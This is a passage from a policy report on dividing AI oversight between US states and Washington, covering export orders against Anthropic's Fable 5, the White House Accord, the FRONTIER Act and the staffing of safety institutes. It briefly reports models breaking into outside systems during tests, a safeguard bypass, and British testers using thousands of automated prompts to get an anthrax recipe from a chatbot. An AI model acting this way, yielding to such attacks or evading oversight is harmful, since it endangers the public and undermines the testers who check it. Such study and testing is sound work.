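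The department had never applied either of them like this. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports had covered model weights, while the letter appears to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The letter also counts using a model over the internet as an export, but the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would make little sense if it already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a few named countries, but the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter.

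Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a criminal in Ohio with American citizenship could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. The order stopped the criminal only because the company had no narrower way to comply. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. Bullock calls the June decision in effect a licensing system, improvised from powers designed for other purposes and without due process for the company. Congress has drafts that would put such a system into law, but none has passed.

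### The White House Accord

After the Fable 5 order, models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests over the summer. The administration again chose voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, and the companies set dates for them on 3 December.

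| Layer | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| A team inside the company that checks the controls | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

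The Accord's controls are supposed to cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from getting into systems they should stay out of. Its deadlines are mostly for setting things up, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The developers also choose the auditors, which is the weakness Bullock saw in the Illinois audit law. Unlike that law, the Accord does not create a legal duty that a court could interpret.

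Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it.

Little in the Accord requires a national government. A governor could have asked for the same four layers, though probably not all six companies would have taken part. State law may even be the way to enforce the Accord. If a company writes the Accord's controls into its SB 53 framework and then ignores them, California's Attorney General can sue. State consumer law might also reach a company that advertises an audit it never commissioned.

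### The case against relying on Washington alone

A developer can decline the NSA's test, and it can miss every date in the Accord without paying a fine. The administration's supporters reply that a company will show more to an agency that cannot punish it, and that a slow compulsory review would help China catch up. The first point has some support, since CAISI and its predecessor got early access to models for years on this basis. But a company that refuses now risks another letter like the one of 12 June, so participation is less voluntary than the order suggests. A developer that sells nothing to the government also has less to lose in Washington than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and it may be the one to worry about.

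A government can also use powers this broad for political ends. The Department of War, to which the NSA belongs, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, four months before the Fable 5 order. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes speculation that the administration was targeting the company. This is unproven, and there is some evidence against it, because on 26 June another developer launched its newest models to a small group of partners first, also at the government's request. But the government never published its letter to Anthropic, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. Defenders can fairly answer that some emergencies leave no time for a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can similarly suspend a state's agreement without a hearing, but a statute defines the emergency.

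Federal policy has also changed direction several times. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Aletihad, 2026). In May 2025 his administration said it would drop Biden's export rule for AI as too burdensome, and thirteen months later it imposed a far broader restriction on one company. A developer that takes two years to build a data centre and train a model on it cannot plan around such changes. A federal statute would be more stable than an executive order, as state laws already are, because only a legislature or a court can undo them. Testing has been more stable than the politics, since CAISI kept Biden's agreements with developers under a new name.

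The NSA could become a single point of failure for AI oversight. Its testers might overlook a dangerous skill, or a president might tell them not to look, and if the tests were secret, nobody outside would notice. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might prefer to keep a model's discoveries to itself. The Fable 5 episode is a small example of how outside researchers can help. Government testers had probed the model's safeguards before release, but researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found the bypass.

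A hypothetical example shows how much a second reviewer might help. Suppose the central tester misses 100 of every 1,000 dangerous models, and a weaker, independent tester would catch 70 per cent of the dangerous models it examined. Only 30 would then get past both. But if the central tester missed 50 of those 100 because the developer had hidden something that would fool any tester, the second tester would catch only 35 of the other 50, and 65 would get through. A second review helps much less if both reviewers depend on the same information from the developer, as state offices do now.

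Defenders of central control can argue that adding a second reviewer also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer could block a release, companies would have to satisfy the most cautious one, and the Fable 5 order shows the harm a doubtful alarm can do. That is a good argument against giving fifty states a veto, but a weaker one against letting a state, or an ally's institute, see the test results and say publicly that they look wrong. Britain's institute already tests American models and publishes some of its findings, although American companies could stop cooperating with it at any time.

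## How would current US proposals divide power between the states and Washington?

Congress could decide by statute which AI laws the states may keep. Its members have written at least half a dozen proposals for doing so since May 2025, but none has become law. The proposals divide authority between the states and the federal government differently, and small differences in wording can determine whether a law like California's SB 53 stays in force.

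### From a moratorium to a litigation task force

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI models or systems, and Congress offered no federal rules in their place. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the example of an ordinance in Portland, Oregon, that restricts businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Portland would have lost the power to enforce it, although no federal rule conflicted with it.

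The moratorium's supporters shortened it to five years and made it a condition of new federal broadband money. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans still opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Supporters tried again that November, through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, instructed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and put states with listed laws at risk of losing some broadband funding. It also called for a legislative proposal that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety.

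A president cannot displace state law by executive order. David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, points out in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that courts presume state law stands unless Congress has clearly decided otherwise. The task force therefore has to rely on the Constitution and existing statutes. Its first case, against Colorado's AI Act, rested on equal protection, and Colorado replaced the Act before a judge ruled on that argument. The replacement removed the duty the administration objected to, but the case set no precedent for use against California or New York.

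### Development and use: the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two House members published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted stronger oversight of AI. Obernolte accepted federal safety rules for frontier models, and Trahan accepted limits on the states.

Under the draft, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to checks by independent verification organisations licensed by CAISI. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development means everything a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, testing, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States would keep their laws on how companies sell and use AI, along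 with general law such as product liability. This division is close to the one Frazier recommends.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office, the federal rules would replace SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts. They would also override California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The office's reason for overriding AB 2013 was that it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies, whereas the draft concentrates disclosure on frontier developers.

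The federal draft would have improved on the state rules in at least one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might well have covered the Hugging Face break-in that California's SB 53 missed. But the draft would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, rather than the 72 hours allowed by New York and Illinois.

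Development is hard to separate from use because a company can sometimes obey a rule about use only by changing the model. Suppose a state requires companion chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm. One company might comply by adding a filter that checks each answer. Another might find that its filter misses too much and that only further training works. The second company could then argue that the state was regulating development.

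Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that kept states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk and said it was regulating sales, but the Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Congress could avoid this reading by displacing only laws that "expressly" regulate development, a word it used in its 2003 law on spam email. Bullock thinks the draft's wording would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement AI law and might displace the many state laws on chatbots and children.

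The draft would let state attorneys general see confidential reports from developers and sue under the federal rules. Trahan's office argues that this keeps the federal government from becoming a single point of failure. State enforcement would help if federal officials were too busy or unwilling to sue, but it couldn't make up for a weak federal rule, because states could enforce only the duties in that rule.

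The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. Bullock worries most about the laws that states would otherwise pass during those three years, as models become more capable and the risks become harder to deny. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

### One-to-one replacement

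Bullock prefers that Congress displace state laws only on subjects where it sets federal rules of its own. In Bullock's example, a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish safety information and protect whistleblowers would displace state laws on those two subjects. State rules on audits, chatbots and self-driving cars would remain.

Federal airline law shows that even a deregulatory statute can displace state law narrowly. In 1978 Congress decided that competition should set fares and routes, and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". States kept their rules on liability for damaged luggage, zoning around airports and the duties of airport security staff. The AI moratorium would have been equivalent to barring all state laws about aeroplanes. Congress has sometimes displaced a broad category of state law, as it did with requirements for medical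 devices, but in that case it had built an elaborate federal system to replace it.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has proposed a bargain whose two sides match less closely. The federal government would require transparency from frontier developers and, for three years, override state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. New York City's hiring law would probably be overridden as an algorithmic discrimination law, but a frontier developer's safety framework would not help a rejected job applicant. Bullock nevertheless credits Ball with defining more clearly than other proposals did what states would lose, but thinks three years may be too long for AI and suggests two.

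A federal law can cover the same subject as the state law it replaces and still be weaker. The national food label that displaced Vermont's was much weaker, and a state that gives up a strict audit law for a lenient federal one would be in the same position. Part of Bullock's answer is to let Congress and the states keep adjusting the division of power, but a state can't show that a stricter rule works while federal law forbids it from trying one.

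### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It keeps the June draft's provisions on frontier models and moves much closer to one-to-one replacement. The changes followed seven weeks of comments. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. The group now supports the bill, according to a release from Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

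Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states and cities from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and reports of AI incidents to government. The bill would preserve general laws, as well as state rules on how deployers use AI, on harm to minors, and on state governments' own use of AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the section targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

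The two levels would use different tests to decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

| | Test for the main duties |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Over $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Over $5 billion in revenue, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |

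All of these apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on its models would be exempt from most of SB 53 but count as large under the federal bill. A company with $600 million in revenue that has spent $900 million on AI development would be subject to most of SB 53 but not count as large under the federal bill. It would lose its main state duties and gain only the lighter federal ones.

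Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, would pass because the expected damage is only $1 billion. It would pass even if most of the benefit went to the company's customers and most of the damage fell on other people. A state could not order its own audit to apply a stricter test.

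The clause on incident reports is broader than its sponsors describe. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, and does not require the incident to be catastrophic. If a state wanted the maker of a diagnostic program to tell its health department whenever the program misses cancers, a company that trains its own model could argue that only the federal government may ask for such reports, even though the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. The clause's heading refers to frontier AI, so a court might read the clause more narrowly. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns of this kind of effect on rules that protect patients and consumers.

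The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or any duty that a state adds after the Act passes. The second meaning would leave SB 53 in place, because it is already in force. The sponsors clearly intend the first, and the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. California would still have strong reason to litigate.

The bill also displaces some state law outside section 9. It would make licensed verification organisations immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. In Bullock's account of Illinois, such suits were the only check on lenient auditors. Federal licensing might be a better check, but if the licensing agency is weak, an injured person still could not sue a careless auditor in state court.

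### Timing, enforcement and emergencies

ARI objects that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules, and firms could begin to qualify only once those rules exist. The bill also has no expiry date. The June draft's three-year limit would have protected states if the federal system never worked properly, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped it when they narrowed the clause. A simple remedy would be to let each state law lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

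Another fault is that the regulator could apparently narrow the bill's coverage but not widen it. The summary from Trahan's office describes a power to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but none to lower them. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with a tenth of today's compute, some of those developers would have no federal or state duty to report incidents until Congress acted.

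State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules after opting in to receive developers' reports, but the bill gives priority to the US Attorney General. Suppose Illinois sues a developer in March for hiding audit findings. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violation in April, Illinois's case stops. It can resume if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect the company could therefore sue and settle for a small sum. The embarrassment of a public settlement would deter this somewhat, but state enforcement is a weaker safeguard than the sponsors suggest, and it works best when federal officials do nothing.

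The bill reserves emergency orders for the federal government. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A longer suspension would require written findings and a new justification every 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to defend the order. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk in any other way. This would prevent a repeat of the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5, but only if officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason.

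That restriction does not cover states, and none of the three areas in section 9 includes shutting a model down. California's November recommendations for an emergency shutdown power and a cap on automated AI research might therefore survive the FRONTIER Act, even though they would affect the rest of the country far more than SB 53 does. A developer would argue that such laws obstruct Congress's purpose, which is one of the grounds for implied preemption. It could also point out that the bill protects state rules on use only if they impose no duties on how developers build models. A court might well agree. But Congress would be leaving judges to decide the fate of the state laws that most affect the rest of the country, while expressly displacing those that affect it least.

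### A federal floor, and the Senate's talks

Three House members published a different plan on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and co-sponsor Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants to leave her state room for its own safeguards. The sponsors are still working on the bill's text. Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act also moved towards a federal floor.

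Two months earlier, ARI (2026) had joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other advocacy groups in a letter asking the Senate for a federal floor, binding safety standards written by the government, and compulsory independent audits. Public Knowledge also signed the letter, although it endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which contains a ceiling in three areas. The two positions are compatible if the group sees the bill as the best compromise available.

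*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft by Republican majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text when Stan wrote in September, so people outside the negotiations could not tell how many state laws it would override.

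The case for displacing state law is stronger if Washington can block models than if it only requires developers to publish documents. A state that forbids a model Washington has tested and approved is contradicting a considered decision, but if Washington only collects reports, the state is filling a gap. The Senate negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests, and the strength of their case depends on who does.

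Senator Maria Cantwell has released a separate framework for frontier AI. In response, Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that any federal framework must be a single statute that overrides state law, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new provisions on keeping models contained, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The bill was referred to two committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in August.

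### Three California laws under each proposal

The differences between the proposals are clearer when each is applied to three California laws: SB 53, AB 2013 and SB 243. AB 2013 requires summaries of training data to state whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, requires operators to have a plan for suicidal users, gives minors extra protection and, from July 2027, requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

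| Proposal | AB 2013 (training data) | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | SB 53 (frontier safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft | Blocked for three years | Mostly survives; duties that require retraining are doubtful | Blocked for three years |
| One-to-one, with federal rules on safety disclosure, audits and incidents | Survives | Survives | Blocked, except whistleblower protection |
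| FRONTIER Act | Probably survives | Mostly survives; the yearly report is doubtful | Blocked with no end date, except whistleblower protection |
| Federal floor | Survives | Survives | Survives; developers must meet the stricter rule |

The two bills by Obernolte and Trahan would treat AB 2013 differently. The June draft would block the law because training data is part of development. Under the FRONTIER Act, a disclosure about training matters only if it relates to catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 deals mainly with copyright, privacy and where the data came from. A developer could argue that a list of datasets also reveals whether a model learned from research on viruses, though that was not the law's purpose.

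The FRONTIER Act expressly protects SB 243's rules for minors. SB 243's suicide provisions also cover adults, so they depend on the act's more general protection for state rules on the use of AI. The yearly report that SB 243 requires is harder to defend. A company such as OpenAI, which both develops the model and runs the chatbot, could argue that a count of users in crisis is a developer's report of safety incidents to a state. California would answer that the duty applies to chatbot operators, whether or not they built the model. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the clause on incident reports to incidents that bear on catastrophic risk.

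SB 53 would lose the most under almost every proposal, but Californians would keep some of its protection. The FRONTIER Act would replace parts of the law with federal audits and a broader definition of a reportable incident. SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive because the FRONTIER Act has none, a gap that ARI also criticises.

### Uniformity or state freedom?

Supporters of a single national rule worry about cost and speed. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The White House argues that state rules could also slow American companies in their race with China. Another argument, which Bullock accepts as reasonable, is that the government should act early because a bad rule becomes hard to remove once companies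 and regulators have built their procedures around it.

There is little evidence that state AI laws are causing harm now. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that those then in force placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. More have taken effect since, but a developer can satisfy all three frontier laws with little extra work. Companies have a better argument about future state laws. If California capped automated AI research and Texas did not, a developer could not follow a different rule in each state with the same model. A national rule for training would solve that problem without requiring Washington to displace state laws on chatbots or on describing training data.

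States reply that Congress has had the chance to legislate. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws within about ten months, while Congress has not passed one. Congress also took text for its own drafts from state laws, which a broad federal ban on state laws would have prevented. States would have less reason to test new rules if Congress could cancel them at any time.

Bullock argues for moving slowly for the same reason. Congress learns which state laws are harmful by seeing them in operation, or at least by seeing people try to comply. Control of airport noise, like electricity regulation, took decades to settle, because early lawmakers could not have foreseen jets or modern airports.

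Bullock also recognises the risk that if Congress does nothing, officials will improvise with export controls, as they did with Fable 5. Frontier safety may not allow decades of adjustment, but it is one of the few subjects on which Congress can already learn from several state laws. The case for displacing state law is therefore stronger for frontier safety than for hiring software or companion chatbots, where states are still experimenting.

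Senate politics make a narrow law harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption need some Democrats, and Democrats who want federal safety rules need Republicans. Many Republicans and companies want preemption in return for accepting those rules. A federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, gives them less, so its sponsors will have to persuade them that federal safety rules are still worth having.

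### Assigning subjects to each level

Some proposals divide power by subject. Beier would give the federal government the main role in national security, cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear materials and serious cross-border crime. States would keep control over the local effects of data centres, including electricity rates and water use, and over lawsuits for fraud and negligence. Beier regards SB 53 as a good temporary measure that a similar federal law could replace.

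The list works well for the pathogen case from the first section but badly for facilities that fall under both levels of government. Beier puts dams, water systems and the electrical grid under federal leadership because attacks on them threaten national security, but state utility commissions already regulate much of what these systems do. If an AI system controls one town's water treatment, a hacker who gets in through it is a federal concern, while a dosing error that poisons residents is a matter for the state's drinking-water officials. The same inspection might have to check for both problems. For such a plant, as for the hiring software, it is better to ask which level should do each task.

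Hung favours shared authority over separate lists of federal and state powers. The federal government would set minimum standards and write model laws that it encourages states to adopt. Agencies at both levels could write some rules jointly, and a state could apply for a waiver to do something different. A waiver would let a state show that a stricter rule works without giving all fifty the same freedom at once, but the federal government can easily withdraw one, as it has with California's car-emission waivers. An AI waiver would need a fixed term so that a state could finish its experiment even after a change of president.

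## How scarce is the expertise, and can small regulators borrow it?

A state that wins a waiver, or is free to go beyond a federal minimum, still has to find people who can do the work. Statisticians who could audit hiring software live in every state. People who can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon are much rarer, and many of them work for the companies a regulator would want to check.

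### How many experts governments have

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | A few dozen | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Over 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 140, about 40 of them in its safety unit | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Dutch data-protection authority, algorithm oversight | – | €3.6 million planned for 2026 |
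| New York's new frontier AI office | Still to be decided | Fees from large developers |

CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is small for the role American proposals give it. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and support. With IFP's allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing, $15 million pays for about 33 people.

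Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's appropriation alone at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Although the ratios differ, both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on its institute.

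The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). The president has requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most a procedural ceiling allowed. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for basic tests and $84 million for everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. By that estimate, $100 million would roughly cover the work, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

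The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*), so it seems to have grown more slowly than planned. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates frontier models.

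Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. That would make roughly 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

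Figures for lower-level authorities are harder to find. The AI Act requires member states to tell the European Commission every two years how much money and how many staff their authorities have. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on member states giving those authorities adequate resources. The Dutch figure in the table comes from a 2022 plan and covers only the coordination of algorithm oversight. California's law assigned incident reports to an emergency office that mostly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes.

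Chinese provinces do not routinely publish how many people review AI services, but the number of approved filings gives some idea of the reviewers' experience. The national regulator approved 133 new filings in September and October 2026. If the 28 provinces outside the leading three had their usual share of about 38 per cent, each of their offices handled fewer than one successful filing a month on average. Officials who see so few models learn slowly, even with a good national standard.

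### Pay, and what else attracts people

The UK AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is almost exactly the top of the ordinary US federal scale in Washington, which IFP uses in its estimates. Many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

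They chose the institute partly for its work, which some call a "tour of duty". In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A state office could perhaps match £145,000, but it would struggle to offer unreleased models or the attention of a head of government, so money alone probably wouldn't fill its posts.

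Rules against conflicts of interest add to the cost of hiring. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Few candidates stand to lose that much, but AI companies pay much of their staff's earnings in shares, and a regulator has good reason to make recruits sell them.

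### What each task demands

Checking the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires takes mostly legal training. The EU AI Office's first requests for information take similar skills, because officials draft questions, read the answers and look for contradictions. A developer's claim that its tests found no serious biological risk is harder to judge, because the reader needs experience running such tests.

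Auditing a hiring tool takes statistics and some knowledge of employment. In the earlier example, software passed 100 of 400 men and 54 of 300 women, an impact ratio of 0.72. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. With half as many applicants and the same pass rates, it would arise about 12 times in 100, and the auditor should hesitate to call it evidence of bias. The auditor also has to decide which applicants to count and what to do about people who did not state their sex or race. Universities train thousands of people a year who can do this work, and New York City's department could do it with one or two of them on its staff.

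Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different work, which takes programmers who know how safeguards fail and specialists who can tell whether, for example, a weapon recipe would work. The New York Times watched four of the British institute's experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A similar effort got hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with other federal departments, because the specialists work there.

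The testers also have to find the most the model can do. Its performance depends on the software around it, so they try many arrangements. Then they read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because a question was faulty. Mistakes in this work mostly make the model seem less dangerous than it is, as when a tester gives up after an hour or uses clumsy software. A state with a weak testing team may therefore be worse off than a state with none, if officials treat the team's results as reassurance.

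### One team, ten teams or fifty

Suppose a programme for testing frontier models needs 40 people whether it covers one developer or ten. At IFP's rates they would cost 40 × $350,000 = $14 million. Adding 10 per cent for overheads makes $15.4 million, and a further 18 per cent for contractors and computing brings the total to about $18.2 million, which is more than CAISI's whole budget.

The total cost to a country with n offices is

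nF + Qv

where F is the fixed cost of each office, Q is the number of cases in the whole country and v is the cost of handling one case. For testing, F is $18.2 million. Let there be 20 new models a year, each of which costs another $500,000 to test. For complaints about hiring software, let F be $300,000 for training and computer systems, and let there be 20,000 complaints a year. A local office spends $5,000 on each. A single national office spends $6,000, because its inspectors have to travel and learn about each local labour market. Apart from IFP's rates, all these numbers are illustrative.

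| Cost in millions of dollars a year | One office | Ten offices | Fifty offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing 20 frontier models | 28 | 192 | 919 |
| Handling 20,000 complaints | 120 | 103 | 115 |

Testing by a single team costs $1.4 million per model, and using fifty state teams would raise that to about $46 million without adding any testing, since each team would cover only the developers in its own state. Even with the money, the states could not find enough experts. Ten teams would need 400, well above the combined technical staff of CAISI, the British institute and the EU's safety unit, and fifty would need 2,000.

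Complaints cost about the same to handle in any office, because nearly all the money pays for time spent on individual cases. Merging ten local offices into one saves $2.7 million in fixed costs but adds $20 million in travel and lost local knowledge. At these costs, local handling stays cheaper until there are 68 offices. That would change if a national office could handle each complaint for less, for example because most complaints concern the same three products. Even then, the country could send those products to one laboratory and keep interviews and inspections local.

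A cheaper way to get several reviewers is for the central team to build the tests and let others run them. IFP says that most of the early work goes into building tests, and that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major updates. If ten state offices each needed only five people to run those tests, together they would cost about $23 million a year, instead of $182 million for ten full teams. That might be a fair price for ten more opinions, although any flaw in the tests would affect them all.

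IFP's "many years" looks optimistic for hacking tests. The British institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and by May 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones, so someone has to build a harder test, and states that had learned only to run the old one would have to wait.

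### The EU's pool of experts

The AI Act lets national authorities borrow experts in several ways. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of independent specialists, who must have no ties to AI developers, keep what they learn confidential and declare their interests publicly. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and helps it develop tests. It can also formally alert the Office to a model that it thinks poses a serious risk across the Union, including one below the compute threshold. These alerts partly address the problem of small but dangerous models, provided the panel hears about them.

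Under Article 69, a member state can call on the panel's experts for its own enforcement and may have to pay for their time. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing support structures, laboratories that test AI systems for market surveillance authorities and give them technical advice. If Luxembourg's authority doubted a hospital's triage software, it could hire a panel member to read the technical documents, send the software to a designated laboratory, and ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if the developer would not provide it. Luxembourg's own officials would still visit the hospital, decide whether the product breaks the law and defend the decision in court.

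The panel has 60 members and first met in the summer of 2026. If each member worked 20 days a year, the total would be 1,200 days, or the work of five or six full-time people, shared among 27 countries and the AI Office. EU medicines regulation uses whole teams from national agencies and pays them from company fees, which gives a small country a reason to build up expertise that others will use. A professor's work on a panel does not build an experienced office that remains after the assignment ends.

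The Commission also controls much of this supply, because it appoints the panel and chooses the laboratories. If it needs the same few experts for its own enforcement against a large developer, a national authority with a case about exam-marking software may have to wait. Member states can reduce their dependence on the Commission by sharing experience directly, as their representatives on the AI Board did on market surveillance in November 2026 (Uuk).

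### How insurance commissioners share work

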